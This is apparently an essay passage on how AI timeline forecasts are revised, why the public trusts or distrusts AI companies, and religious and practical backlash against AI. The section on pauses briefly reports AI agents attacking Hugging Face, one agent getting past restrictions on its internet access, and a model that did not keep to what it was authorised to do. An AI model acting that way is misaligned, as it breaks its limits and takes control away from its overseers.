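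Now suppose 2026 passes and nothing happens. The forecaster removes that year and scales up the probabilities of the remaining years, which moves the median six months later, to the end of 2029. The forecaster has learned only that 2026 was uneventful. Some delay of this kind is normal and doesn't mean that anybody has lost faith in the original reasoning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland have published an unusually full history of their forecasts. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median forecasts for when AI will match top human experts at nearly every mental task. They reconstructed some of the early medians after the fact.

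| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

When the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts, *The Guardian* ran a story that the *Irish Examiner* also carried, under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, but it set that guess beside dates from a new model, including 2034 for superintelligence. A reader could easily conclude that doomsday had moved by seven years. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and several other papers had compared an old mode, or most likely year, with a different kind of figure, and had credited Kokotajlo with results that used Lifland's settings. It conceded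 that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's own median for expert-level AI had moved by less than three years.

Another article, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, tried to correct the impression that 2027 had been a certainty, but wrongly called it a "central estimate".

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The main reason for the change was that AI systems were completing longer programming tasks than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened the forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

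In November, METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, published a report on its 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up at under 4 per cent. If METR is right, these forecasters, who are famous for alarming dates, made one of their worst errors by underestimating the pace of progress.

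METR may be wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying that it would help competitors. OpenAI then released more detailed data about its own work and found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations predict, and that the gap has been growing.

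The press treated the revisions as news about the forecasters' state of mind. In January it reported that a doomsayer had backed down. In November Mother Jones opened with alarmed quotations, including Kokotajlo calling himself "scared, sad, and angry", though the article later gave a careful account of the doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought some people were overreacting and others were making a change they should have made months earlier.

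A forecaster whose dates always move in the same direction should have anticipated the next move. Kokotajlo's dates moved steadily earlier until 2022, then later, then earlier again. That pattern is better, but swings of several years within eighteen months suggest that nobody should plan around the exact date. Experts also don't revise their forecasts independently. Wiblin (2026), who hosts an interview podcast, described how short forecasts spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and how opinion swung back even further later that year. When several experts change their minds in the same month, they may be reacting to the same news and to one another.

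In 2021, Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast of the years up to 2026 that Astral Codex Ten considered remarkably accurate. Two of the events he misdated, American limits on chip exports and an AI that could win at the board game Diplomacy, happened earlier than he predicted.

The team also grades *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted. By August they had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Their biggest error was expecting AI to matter much more to ordinary people by then, when the survey they had chosen as a measure showed no change.

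*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that, since August, its forecasts have assumed development goes as fast as the technology allows. This is a reasonable choice for people asking for a slowdown. But if companies or governments do slow development, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast dates were wrong. A second forecast that included the chance of a slowdown would keep the forecasters accountable.

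### Errors of caution

The mistakes of people who predict too little progress rarely make headlines. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other questions, how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. By the same arithmetic as before, this result would have multiplied the odds favouring a forecaster who had said 30 per cent over the superforecasters by 13. If AI had fallen short, those odds would have dropped by about a quarter.

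The institute reported in 2026 that, judging by recent test results, its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. Specialists have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised an earlier estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30.

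These errors show that a forecast of slow progress isn't automatically the careful one. A speaker who says "probably not for fifty years" sounds sober but is also making a forecast, and the public almost never goes back to check it. The errors don't show that the Singularity is close, because an expert may underestimate a model's score on a mathematics test and still be right that hospitals will take decades to change.

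### False alarms and admitted doubt

Multifoliaterose's critics on LessWrong blamed some of the public's doubt on a long history of false alarms. Researchers have learned most about the effects of false alarms from weather warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false, presumably because some residents had stopped taking shelter. But JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported in 2019, from a survey of about 4,200 people in the south-eastern states, that people didn't know how often their local warnings were false and that the true rate didn't predict whether they took shelter.

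If people keep such a poor count of warnings that affect their own homes, they are unlikely to keep a better count of forecasts about AI. They will mostly remember the misses that somebody reminds them of. Opponents can therefore always bring up Good's missed forecast with little effort, but one wrong date needn't ruin a speaker's credibility.

Stating a probability seems to help. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using a forecast and a computer's advice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and make better decisions. Someone who has been told that the chance of freezing is 30 per cent can understand why most such nights stay above freezing.

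Speakers often worry that admitting doubt will make them look weak. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how it affects trust with nearly 6,000 people, partly through a real BBC news article. People trusted a figure and its source only slightly less when the figure came with a numerical range. Trust fell more when people were told only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

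The kind of uncertainty a speaker admits also affects trust. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Readers trusted the scientists more when the prediction included a best and a worst case, but the gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could work out the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This is a problem for speakers who follow Vinge, whose main point was that nobody can work out the full effects of the Singularity. His date range of 2005 to 2030 is probably a better model for a public talk than his image of a wall across the future.

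Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read trial testimony and found that a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it. A speaker who announces that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 will probably get more attention than one who says it might, but will probably also lose more credibility if it doesn't.

A serious limit of tornado research here is that forecasters issue thousands of warnings, so people can eventually learn how reliable the warnings are, but a Singularity would happen at most once. People may also act on a warning and prevent the disaster, which will make the warning look false.

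### Why people discount what a company says

Sellers gain from praising their products, so their praise tells a buyer very little. An honest company and a dishonest one would both say that their AI will cure diseases. Warnings ought to be more informative because they seem to go against the speaker's interest, and people do find such statements persuasive. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read a convicted criminal's views on the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor.

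Listeners disagree about whether an AI executive who warns about AI is speaking against the company's interest, like the criminal who wants stricter courts. A warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, or it may advertise a powerful product, as Vinsel's theory of criti-hype suggests. A calm message is just as ambiguous. In November, OpenAI published data showing that AI had sped up its research only a little. The finding is more believable because OpenAI passed up a chance to boast, but the company was also under investigation and might have liked legislators to think that nothing dramatic was happening.

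A company has some interest in almost anything it could say, so pointing out that interest does very little to show whether a claim is true. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check the claim. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely in 2027 than in 2028. He relied partly on a test by P-Zero Research of how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results. Anthropic's own model ranked first and beat the human baseline. Clark has an interest in this forecast, but readers can examine the test for themselves. It used eight tasks and 24 human experts, and it didn't measure the ability to choose a worthwhile problem.

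Outside inspectors can help only if they are independent of the companies they inspect. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones notes that it works at Anthropic with the company's permission, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to enter. One co-author of the METR report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR said its new rules would require that person to step aside, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Critics and journalists also have interests. Mother Jones disclosed at the end of its article that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

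### Pauses, shelved releases and resignations

Economists use the term *costly signal* for an action that demands too great a sacrifice from someone who is only pretending. Any company can easily talk about danger, but giving up a product launch means losing a lot of money, which makes more sense for a company that believes in the danger than for one that doesn't.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took several steps that the public could judge. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the October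 release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Reuters. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

Shelving the model was probably the most expensive of these, since customers would have paid for it. But a company could also have ordinary reasons to shelve it. An AI that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, and OpenAI had just learned how much trouble such a product could cause. The pauses were also short, and outsiders can't easily tell how much work stopped.

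Some people will see OpenAI's caution as marketing, and they have a precedent. In February 2019, the company said it would not release the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of danger in computer security. It began rolling the model out two days later, with the most dangerous abilities restricted. On 29 September, the day after the news about the shelved model, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

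Marketing explains the announcement about Astra better than it explains the shelved release. A model described as almost too dangerous to sell may impress buyers, but they can't buy it until it is released. How much income OpenAI gave up depends on how long it waited. The Random Archivist, who admits to being probably wrong, writes in the personal newsletter *2027* that OpenAI published a safety document for a later Astra model on 17 November. If that is correct and the model went on sale, the delay cost the company weeks of income rather than years.

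Promising to act in future is much easier than acting. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. A listener who had taken the pledge as evidence of sincerity would have given the company credit for a promise it could drop before having to make a sacrifice.

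Individuals can send clearer signals because outsiders can see what they stand to lose. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, puts the shares he risked at about $2 million. OpenAI let him keep them after an outcry online and among employees, but he couldn't have known this when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the signal. NDTV reported that another researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone.

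It is hard to believe that either man was advertising his former employer's product, but a sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere. Kokotajlo was presumably just as sincere when his median forecast was 2027 as when it was the end of 2030, and at least one of those dates must be a poor guide.

### Two claims from September 2026

Companies lose more trust over claims that outsiders can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. A model saturates a test when it scores so high that the test can no longer measure improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results on the same day. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own method for managing the model's memory of the task. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which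 the foundation considers the fair basis for comparing companies.

Both numbers are real, so OpenAI did not lie. But a reader who saw only the word "saturates" would not have guessed that the standard score was 62.7 per cent. The exaggeration was also unnecessary, because that score would have astonished anyone who knew that the best score on this test in March was about half of one per cent.

Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The argument is about who deserves credit, and nobody seems to dispute that the enzymes exist. "Helped to discover" could mean anything from having the central idea to tidying up someone else's.

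The two cases suggest that speakers who cite a company's result can give the less flattering number first, or say what the humans did before what the machine did. Mathematics may be the easiest field in which to avoid the problem. Mother Jones reported in November that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, however little they trust the company.

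### Whom Americans trust

Americans mostly already have a low opinion of AI and of the people who sell it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used different questions, and each found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

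But public opinion of AI can change. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46 per cent viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. The improvement came just after a month of pauses and warnings, which is some evidence that the warnings hadn't turned people further against AI, though one poll can easily be off by a few points.

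The public views AI companies less favorably than AI itself. In Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. They wanted lawmakers to rein in AI but trusted neither party to do it. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) also says that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests.

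Distrust of the companies hasn't stopped people from believing that AI is dangerous. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post* in which 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and a third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. President Trump has called such warnings a hoax, but 24 per cent of Republicans still saw a high risk, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats.

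The public trusts scientists much more than companies or politicians. In a 2024 Pew survey, 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. The following year, Pew found that only 17 per cent trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. A university researcher may therefore persuade people whom an executive or official could not. But many leading AI scientists work for AI companies or take their money, and speakers with such ties who want to be believed as scientists should disclose them before somebody else does.

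## Does talk of changing religion and social norms provoke backlash?

A listener who trusts a speaker's claim that AI will soon do all paid work, end ageing and let people live on as software may still try to stop AI. Advocates of the Singularity have worried about this since at least 2000, and expected much of the opposition to come from religious people.

Some opponents have *rival beliefs* about souls, creation and death, and think that the promises are false or wicked. Others want to protect *social norms*, such as the expectation that adults will work, raise children and grow old. Others have *practical grievances* about lost jobs, electricity bills, nearby data centres or the power of a few companies. One person can have all of these objections, but a speaker needs to know which matters most. Leaving immortality out of a talk might calm someone who objects on religious grounds, but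 it won't address practical grievances such as higher electricity bills.

### What advocates feared and advised

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky expected a substantial part of the public to react badly to the Singularity, either because it contradicted their moral principles or because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He thought much of this hostility came from a vague belief that anything unnatural is immoral. He therefore advised against offering eternal life or infinite wealth as a reward, since people who think living forever is unnatural would be put off.

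He wanted advocates to give moral reasons that felt nobler than the objection, such as the courage to face the unknown, the joy of healing the world and the "holiness" of creating a mind without hatred. He thought railing against superstition was useless, since nobody gives up their morality just because a stranger tells them to. But if somebody mentioned the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, an advocate could reply that bad television was a poor guide to humanity's future.

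Yudkowsky was probably right that promising immortality repels some people, but one of his substitutes, calling the creation of minds holy, has the same problem. Although most religions approve of healing the sick, many believers think that only God should create minds, and the word "holy" would remind them of that.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute in the early 2010s, began an online introduction to the subject with the story of his move from Christianity to atheism. One reader warned that newcomers might take the arguments for a Singularity as arguments against God, and advised him to keep religion out of the introduction. Another thought the link with atheism would help, because most of the audience were atheists and the most common criticism of the Singularity was that it resembled a religion. The first reader still worried that Muehlhauser would seem to have exchanged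 one faith for another.

Forum commenters have also advised advocates not to call a future AI a god. The engineer Anthony Levandowski used the word in 2017, when he told *Wired* about a church he had founded to prepare for a machine that would "effectively be a god". Many people mocked him, but no religious movement organized against him, and he closed the church a few years later.

Some advocates have been much more provocative about religion. Geraci reports that the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, expected science and technology to banish religion by giving people real rewards instead of psychological compensations. A believer who hears this from an official at a public research agency has a better reason to object than someone whose worries come from science fiction.

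On Transpolitica, David Wood argues that some of the resistance comes from a hope that the soul will survive the body. He thinks this hope can influence people who have given up their religion or who grew up among believers. He believes reasoned argument won't be enough to persuade them, so advocates also need an attractive and credible picture of the future. In his own political project, he gave less prominence to the words "transhumanist" and "technoprogressive", which both had bad associations.

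Wood may be right about why some people resist, but belief in a soul is also a claim about the world. If people have souls that a machine can't copy, uploading would kill them and leave imitations. Changing the vocabulary or describing a more attractive future doesn't answer that objection.

### The Vatican

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published a long document on AI and human intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions that some people expect superintelligence or greatly extended lives, while others fear such changes could eclipse the human person and still others welcome them.

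The Boston Pilot's *Old and new* quotes two claims about how machines differ from people. The first is that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but doesn't have "the ability to think". The second is that AI's abilities can't be compared with the human grasp of reality, because it lacks a body, relationships and the human heart's openness to truth and goodness.

Progress in AI could make the claim about thinking much harder to defend. The claim about bodies and relationships depends far less on what machines can do, so a Catholic who accepts it could also believe that a machine will outperform every scientist. Predictions of uploading are harder to reconcile with Catholic teaching, which holds that a person is a unity of body and soul. Catholics also have a specific objection to calling an AI a god, because the Vatican departments warned that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry.

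Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". A year later he published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal papal teaching letter.

Some of Pope Leo's objections are religious. OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*, a report on his encyclical, says he compared the attempt to build a future without God to the Tower of Babel and also discussed transhumanism. But he also discusses mass unemployment, education, children's screen time, economic inequality and war. RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes his warning that AI tends to give more power to people who already have money, expertise and data. He wants stricter regulation, and he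 wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI develops.

Leo also wrote that human dignity doesn't depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position. This gives Catholics a reason not to feel diminished by a machine with greater abilities. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who helped present the encyclical, called AI "a great human achievement" in CBS News' *Pope Leo calls for "disarming" of AI in technology-focused encyclical* (2026), but added that people can't renounce responsibility for it. An advocate who assumes the Church simply fears technology would misunderstand most of what the pope is asking for.

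### Evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and Buddhists

American evangelicals responded quite directly to some of the Singularity's promises. In April 2019, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which dozens of evangelical leaders signed. The signers approved of AI in medicine but denied that anyone but Jesus Christ could finally eradicate disease and death. They also rejected a life of pure leisure, even if society became rich enough to afford it. This would rule out one of the most popular visions of a good future, where nobody has to work.

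The signatories wrote that they didn't fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan. A believer who is sure of this has less reason to panic about superintelligence than an atheist who thinks nobody is in charge. In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution urging members to help shape AI rather than simply react to it.

In a May 2025 open letter to President Trump, the evangelical pastors Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore said they wanted America to develop powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Many secular researchers would agree with them.

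Jewish writers can draw on centuries of stories about artificial people. In the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who notices that he can't speak and returns him to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that such a being, later known as a golem, could not count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. In 2019, Rabbi Daniel Nevins wrote a legal opinion on AI for Conservative Judaism, a denomination between Orthodox and Reform. He asked whether Jews are liable for work a machine does for them on the Sabbath, whether a robot could perform a religious duty, and whether an artificial agent might ever count as a person, or even as a Jew. He treated these strange possibilities as legal questions to work through, and did not campaign against the technology.

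Muslim scholars often judge AI by the purposes of Islamic law, which include protecting life, faith, intellect, family and property. A technology that saves lives but weakens people's ability to think would serve one of these purposes but undermine another. In January 2023 Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, a senior Muslim jurist, and a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate joined the Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The Call asks for AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure, all of which people can support without agreeing about the soul.

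Buddhists don't generally believe in a permanent soul, which removes one objection to conscious machines. In a conversation with scientists in the 1980s, the Dalai Lama said he could not totally rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, if the physical conditions and the karma were right. But a Buddhist may have reason to doubt promises of endless life, since the tradition teaches that craving for continued existence causes suffering.

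### Believers who want the change

Some religious people are transhumanists. A group of mostly Latter-day Saints founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. Their church teaches that people can become like God, and they think technology may be one of the means God has given them to do it. A Christian Transhumanist Association followed in the 2010s. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox thinker who died in 1903, argued that humanity's common task was to use science to raise the dead.

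These groups are small, and other members of their churches would reject many of their ideas. But they show that the same doctrine can lead people to opposite conclusions. One Christian who believes in the resurrection of the body might condemn uploading as a counterfeit, while another might see the longing behind it as a half-understood version of Christian hope.

The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian who has funded research on ageing, has complained that transhumanism is too modest. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he said that it would change only people's bodies, whereas the goal of Christianity was to transform the soul as well. That autumn he gave lectures suggesting that a modern Antichrist would be somebody who wants to stop science, naming Yudkowsky as an example. Twenty-five years earlier, Yudkowsky had expected religious arguments against building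 AI, but Thiel criticised him in religious terms for wanting to stop building it.

### What surveys find about religious people

The best-known evidence that religion makes people hostile to radical technology comes from surveys about nanotechnology. *Religious beliefs and public attitudes toward nanotechnology in Europe and the United States* (2009), by Dietram Scheufele and colleagues, compared surveys that asked whether nanotechnology was morally acceptable. Of 1,015 Americans, 29.5 per cent said it was, compared with 54.1 per cent of people in Britain, 62.7 per cent in Germany and 72.1 per cent in France. Fewer people said so in more religious countries, even after the researchers allowed for differences in scientific research and schoolchildren's science performance.

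Scheufele thought that religious Americans associated nanotechnology with biotechnology and stem-cell research, and saw all three as playing God. That seems plausible, but countries differ in many ways besides religion, and most people at the time knew very little about nanotechnology. Disapproval didn't turn into much organised opposition. Geraci describes how Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and Kurzweil declared that "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". Even such a radical and public statement didn't stop Congress from passing the bill in 2003 and doubling its spending on nanotechnology research, though perhaps few religious voters heard about his testimony.

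People object more when a technology would change their bodies. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 Americans about editing babies' genes to prevent disease, implanting a chip in the brain to improve thinking, and using synthetic blood to increase strength. At least six in ten of the most religious people thought each of these would meddle with nature and cross a line. Most of the least religious saw them as no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves. But worry extended far beyond the most religious, with 69 per cent of all Americans worried about the brain chip.

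In Michael Laakasuo's research on mind uploading, people who cared a lot about purity were more likely to condemn it. But people who were anxious about death, and people who condemned suicide, were more likely to accept it. A listener with traditional moral views might therefore see uploading as unclean or as a way to save a life.

Religious Americans are only slightly more wary of AI in general than other Americans. The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024) covers an American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults. People who engaged closely with the Bible averaged 2.5 for optimism about AI on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.8 for everyone surveyed, so both groups were mildly pessimistic.

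Religious belief should affect people's views of AI most when the question is about religion. In September 2025 Lifeway Research asked 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers whether AI's influence on Christianity concerned them. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds* reports that 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned, compared with 55 per cent of those without and 61 per cent overall. If evangelicals had been only as concerned as the other churchgoers, the total would have been just 6 points lower.

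Lifeway also asked 1,003 Protestant pastors about using AI themselves. Their most common worries were errors (84 per cent), unverifiable sources (81 per cent) and bias (76 per cent), which university lecturers would probably share. Only 55 per cent gave the theological objection that God has always communicated through human beings and that AI is not a person.

Many believers are also willing to use AI for religious purposes. Christianity Daily's *Half of practicing Christians trust AI for spiritual growth* reports that 48 per cent of practising Christians in a November 2025 Barna Group survey trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. The same research found that most of them worried about AI replacing God but used it anyway, according to Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*.

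NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), a poll of 1,011 adults, found that 15 per cent of people who had used AI had studied Scripture with it and 11 per cent had sought spiritual guidance from it. Nearly seven in ten said they would never seek such guidance. One man who asked an AI about the Book of Isaiah said he had never got a proper answer from his pastors. Another used it to compare Christian views of the end times but checked the answers against the Bible. Both treated AI as a reference book, not as a spiritual authority.

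Party loyalty is another reason to doubt that religion drives the opposition. Republicans are on average more religious than Democrats, but far fewer of them saw a high risk of human extinction in the October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Trump's support for the industry presumably explains some of this gap, which would mean that a president's opinion can outweigh any effect of religion.

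### Other religious settings

Geraci suggested that a society's religious traditions affect how readily it accepts robots, using Japan as his main example. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the new emperor's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Minoru Asada told an interviewer that Japanese people think everything has a soul, and so see a robot as "a friend or partner".

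Surveys offer less support for this idea. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in several countries and found that Americans were the most positive and the Japanese not especially so. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot preacher called Mindar in 2019, but Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues later found that visitors who had heard the robot thought it less credible than a human preacher and gave less money to the temple.

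Geraci admitted that scholars knew almost nothing about how other traditions, such as those of India, would affect robotics. International polls now provide some evidence. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80 per cent of Indonesians thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans and 36 per cent of people in the Netherlands. Indonesia is one of the world's most religious countries and the Netherlands is one of the least. Ipsos interviewed people online, so its Indonesian sample was wealthier and more urban than the population, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another possible explanation is that people in fast-growing economies have seen new technology bring more benefits.

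### Work, family and ageing

Many more people worry about what AI will do to ordinary life. In a May 2026 Elon University survey of Americans, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 69 per cent said that AI would weaken the bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements, 64 per cent chose the one saying that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36 per cent the one saying that it would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from most routine tasks.

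The gloomy statement is about losing "most tasks" and the hopeful one is about losing only routine tasks, so the wording should have favored the hopeful one. It still trailed by 28 points. Respondents couldn't choose a middle answer, which probably makes the public look more divided and more certain than it is.

Pew found a similar worry in 2025, when half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships and only 5 per cent expected it to make them better. The pope has also warned, RNS reports, that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people. People can worry about a teenager who prefers a chatbot to friends without being Catholic or having heard of the Singularity.

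So advocates who talk cheerfully about the end of work are raising a subject that already troubles most people. Altman's joke about fake jobs may amuse programmers, but people whose jobs are a large part of their identity could easily take it as an insult. A speaker can avoid some of this offense by treating income and purpose as separate problems. A basic income might pay the rent of a nurse replaced by a machine, but it would not restore the purpose she found in being needed by her patients.

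Concern about social norms has not stopped people from using AI. In the Elon survey, 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Rainie and Anderson say most people felt generally positive about their own use. People can believe a technology is bad for society and still find it useful, as they do with cars and social media.

### Electricity, jobs and power

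People organise most readily when they can see what they are losing. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that this opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion. Protesters complained about noise, water, electricity bills and the loss of open land. Of the elected officials who opposed the projects, 55 per cent were Republicans and 45 per cent were Democrats.

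Opposition to data centres is a full backlash, in which people have joined groups, gone to meetings and stopped projects. Talk about uploaded minds has very little to do with it. A farmer who doesn't want a data centre next door would object just as much if its owner had never mentioned superintelligence. But grand forecasts contribute indirectly, because companies use them to justify spending so much on data centres. They also give the neighbours another argument. A town might put up with noise from a hospital but not from a building whose owner says it will make most people's jobs obsolete.

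Jobs connect practical grievances with social norms, which may be why messages about them do so well. The same is true of concentrated power. Leo XIV argues in religious language that a few rich people should not decide humanity's future, and a trade unionist can reach the same conclusion on secular grounds. According to OSV News, the pope thinks even "a more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral.

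Nobody seems to have tested directly how much religious claims add to this opposition, for example by telling only half of an audience that AI will make religion obsolete. The limited evidence suggests that practical grievances produce most of the organised action and that fear for social norms is the most widespread concern. Religion seems to matter less as a separate cause of opposition, but it gives opponents a respected leader, a moral vocabulary and a network of congregations that meet weekly.

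### From Fukuyama to the populists

Political opposition to transhumanism began long before the current AI boom, and much of it was secular. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who served on President George W. Bush's bioethics council, chose transhumanism.

He thought it might damage equality first. People have equal rights, he argued, because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people turn themselves into something superior, they may claim superior rights, and people in poor countries will be left behind. He also warned that our good qualities depend on our bad ones, so that if we never felt jealousy, for example, we would never feel love.

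Bostrom replied that equal rights don't require identical abilities, since societies already give the same rights to people who differ enormously in strength and intelligence. This is a good answer to the claim that enhancement must destroy equality, but it is less reassuring politically, because societies took centuries to extend those rights and could withdraw them.

By 2025 the word "transhumanism" had spread from bioethics to populist politics. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had a transhumanism editor on his programme *War Room*, Joe Allen, who published *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* in 2023. Bannon campaigned against a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Senators had many other reasons to vote that way, including child safety and states' rights.

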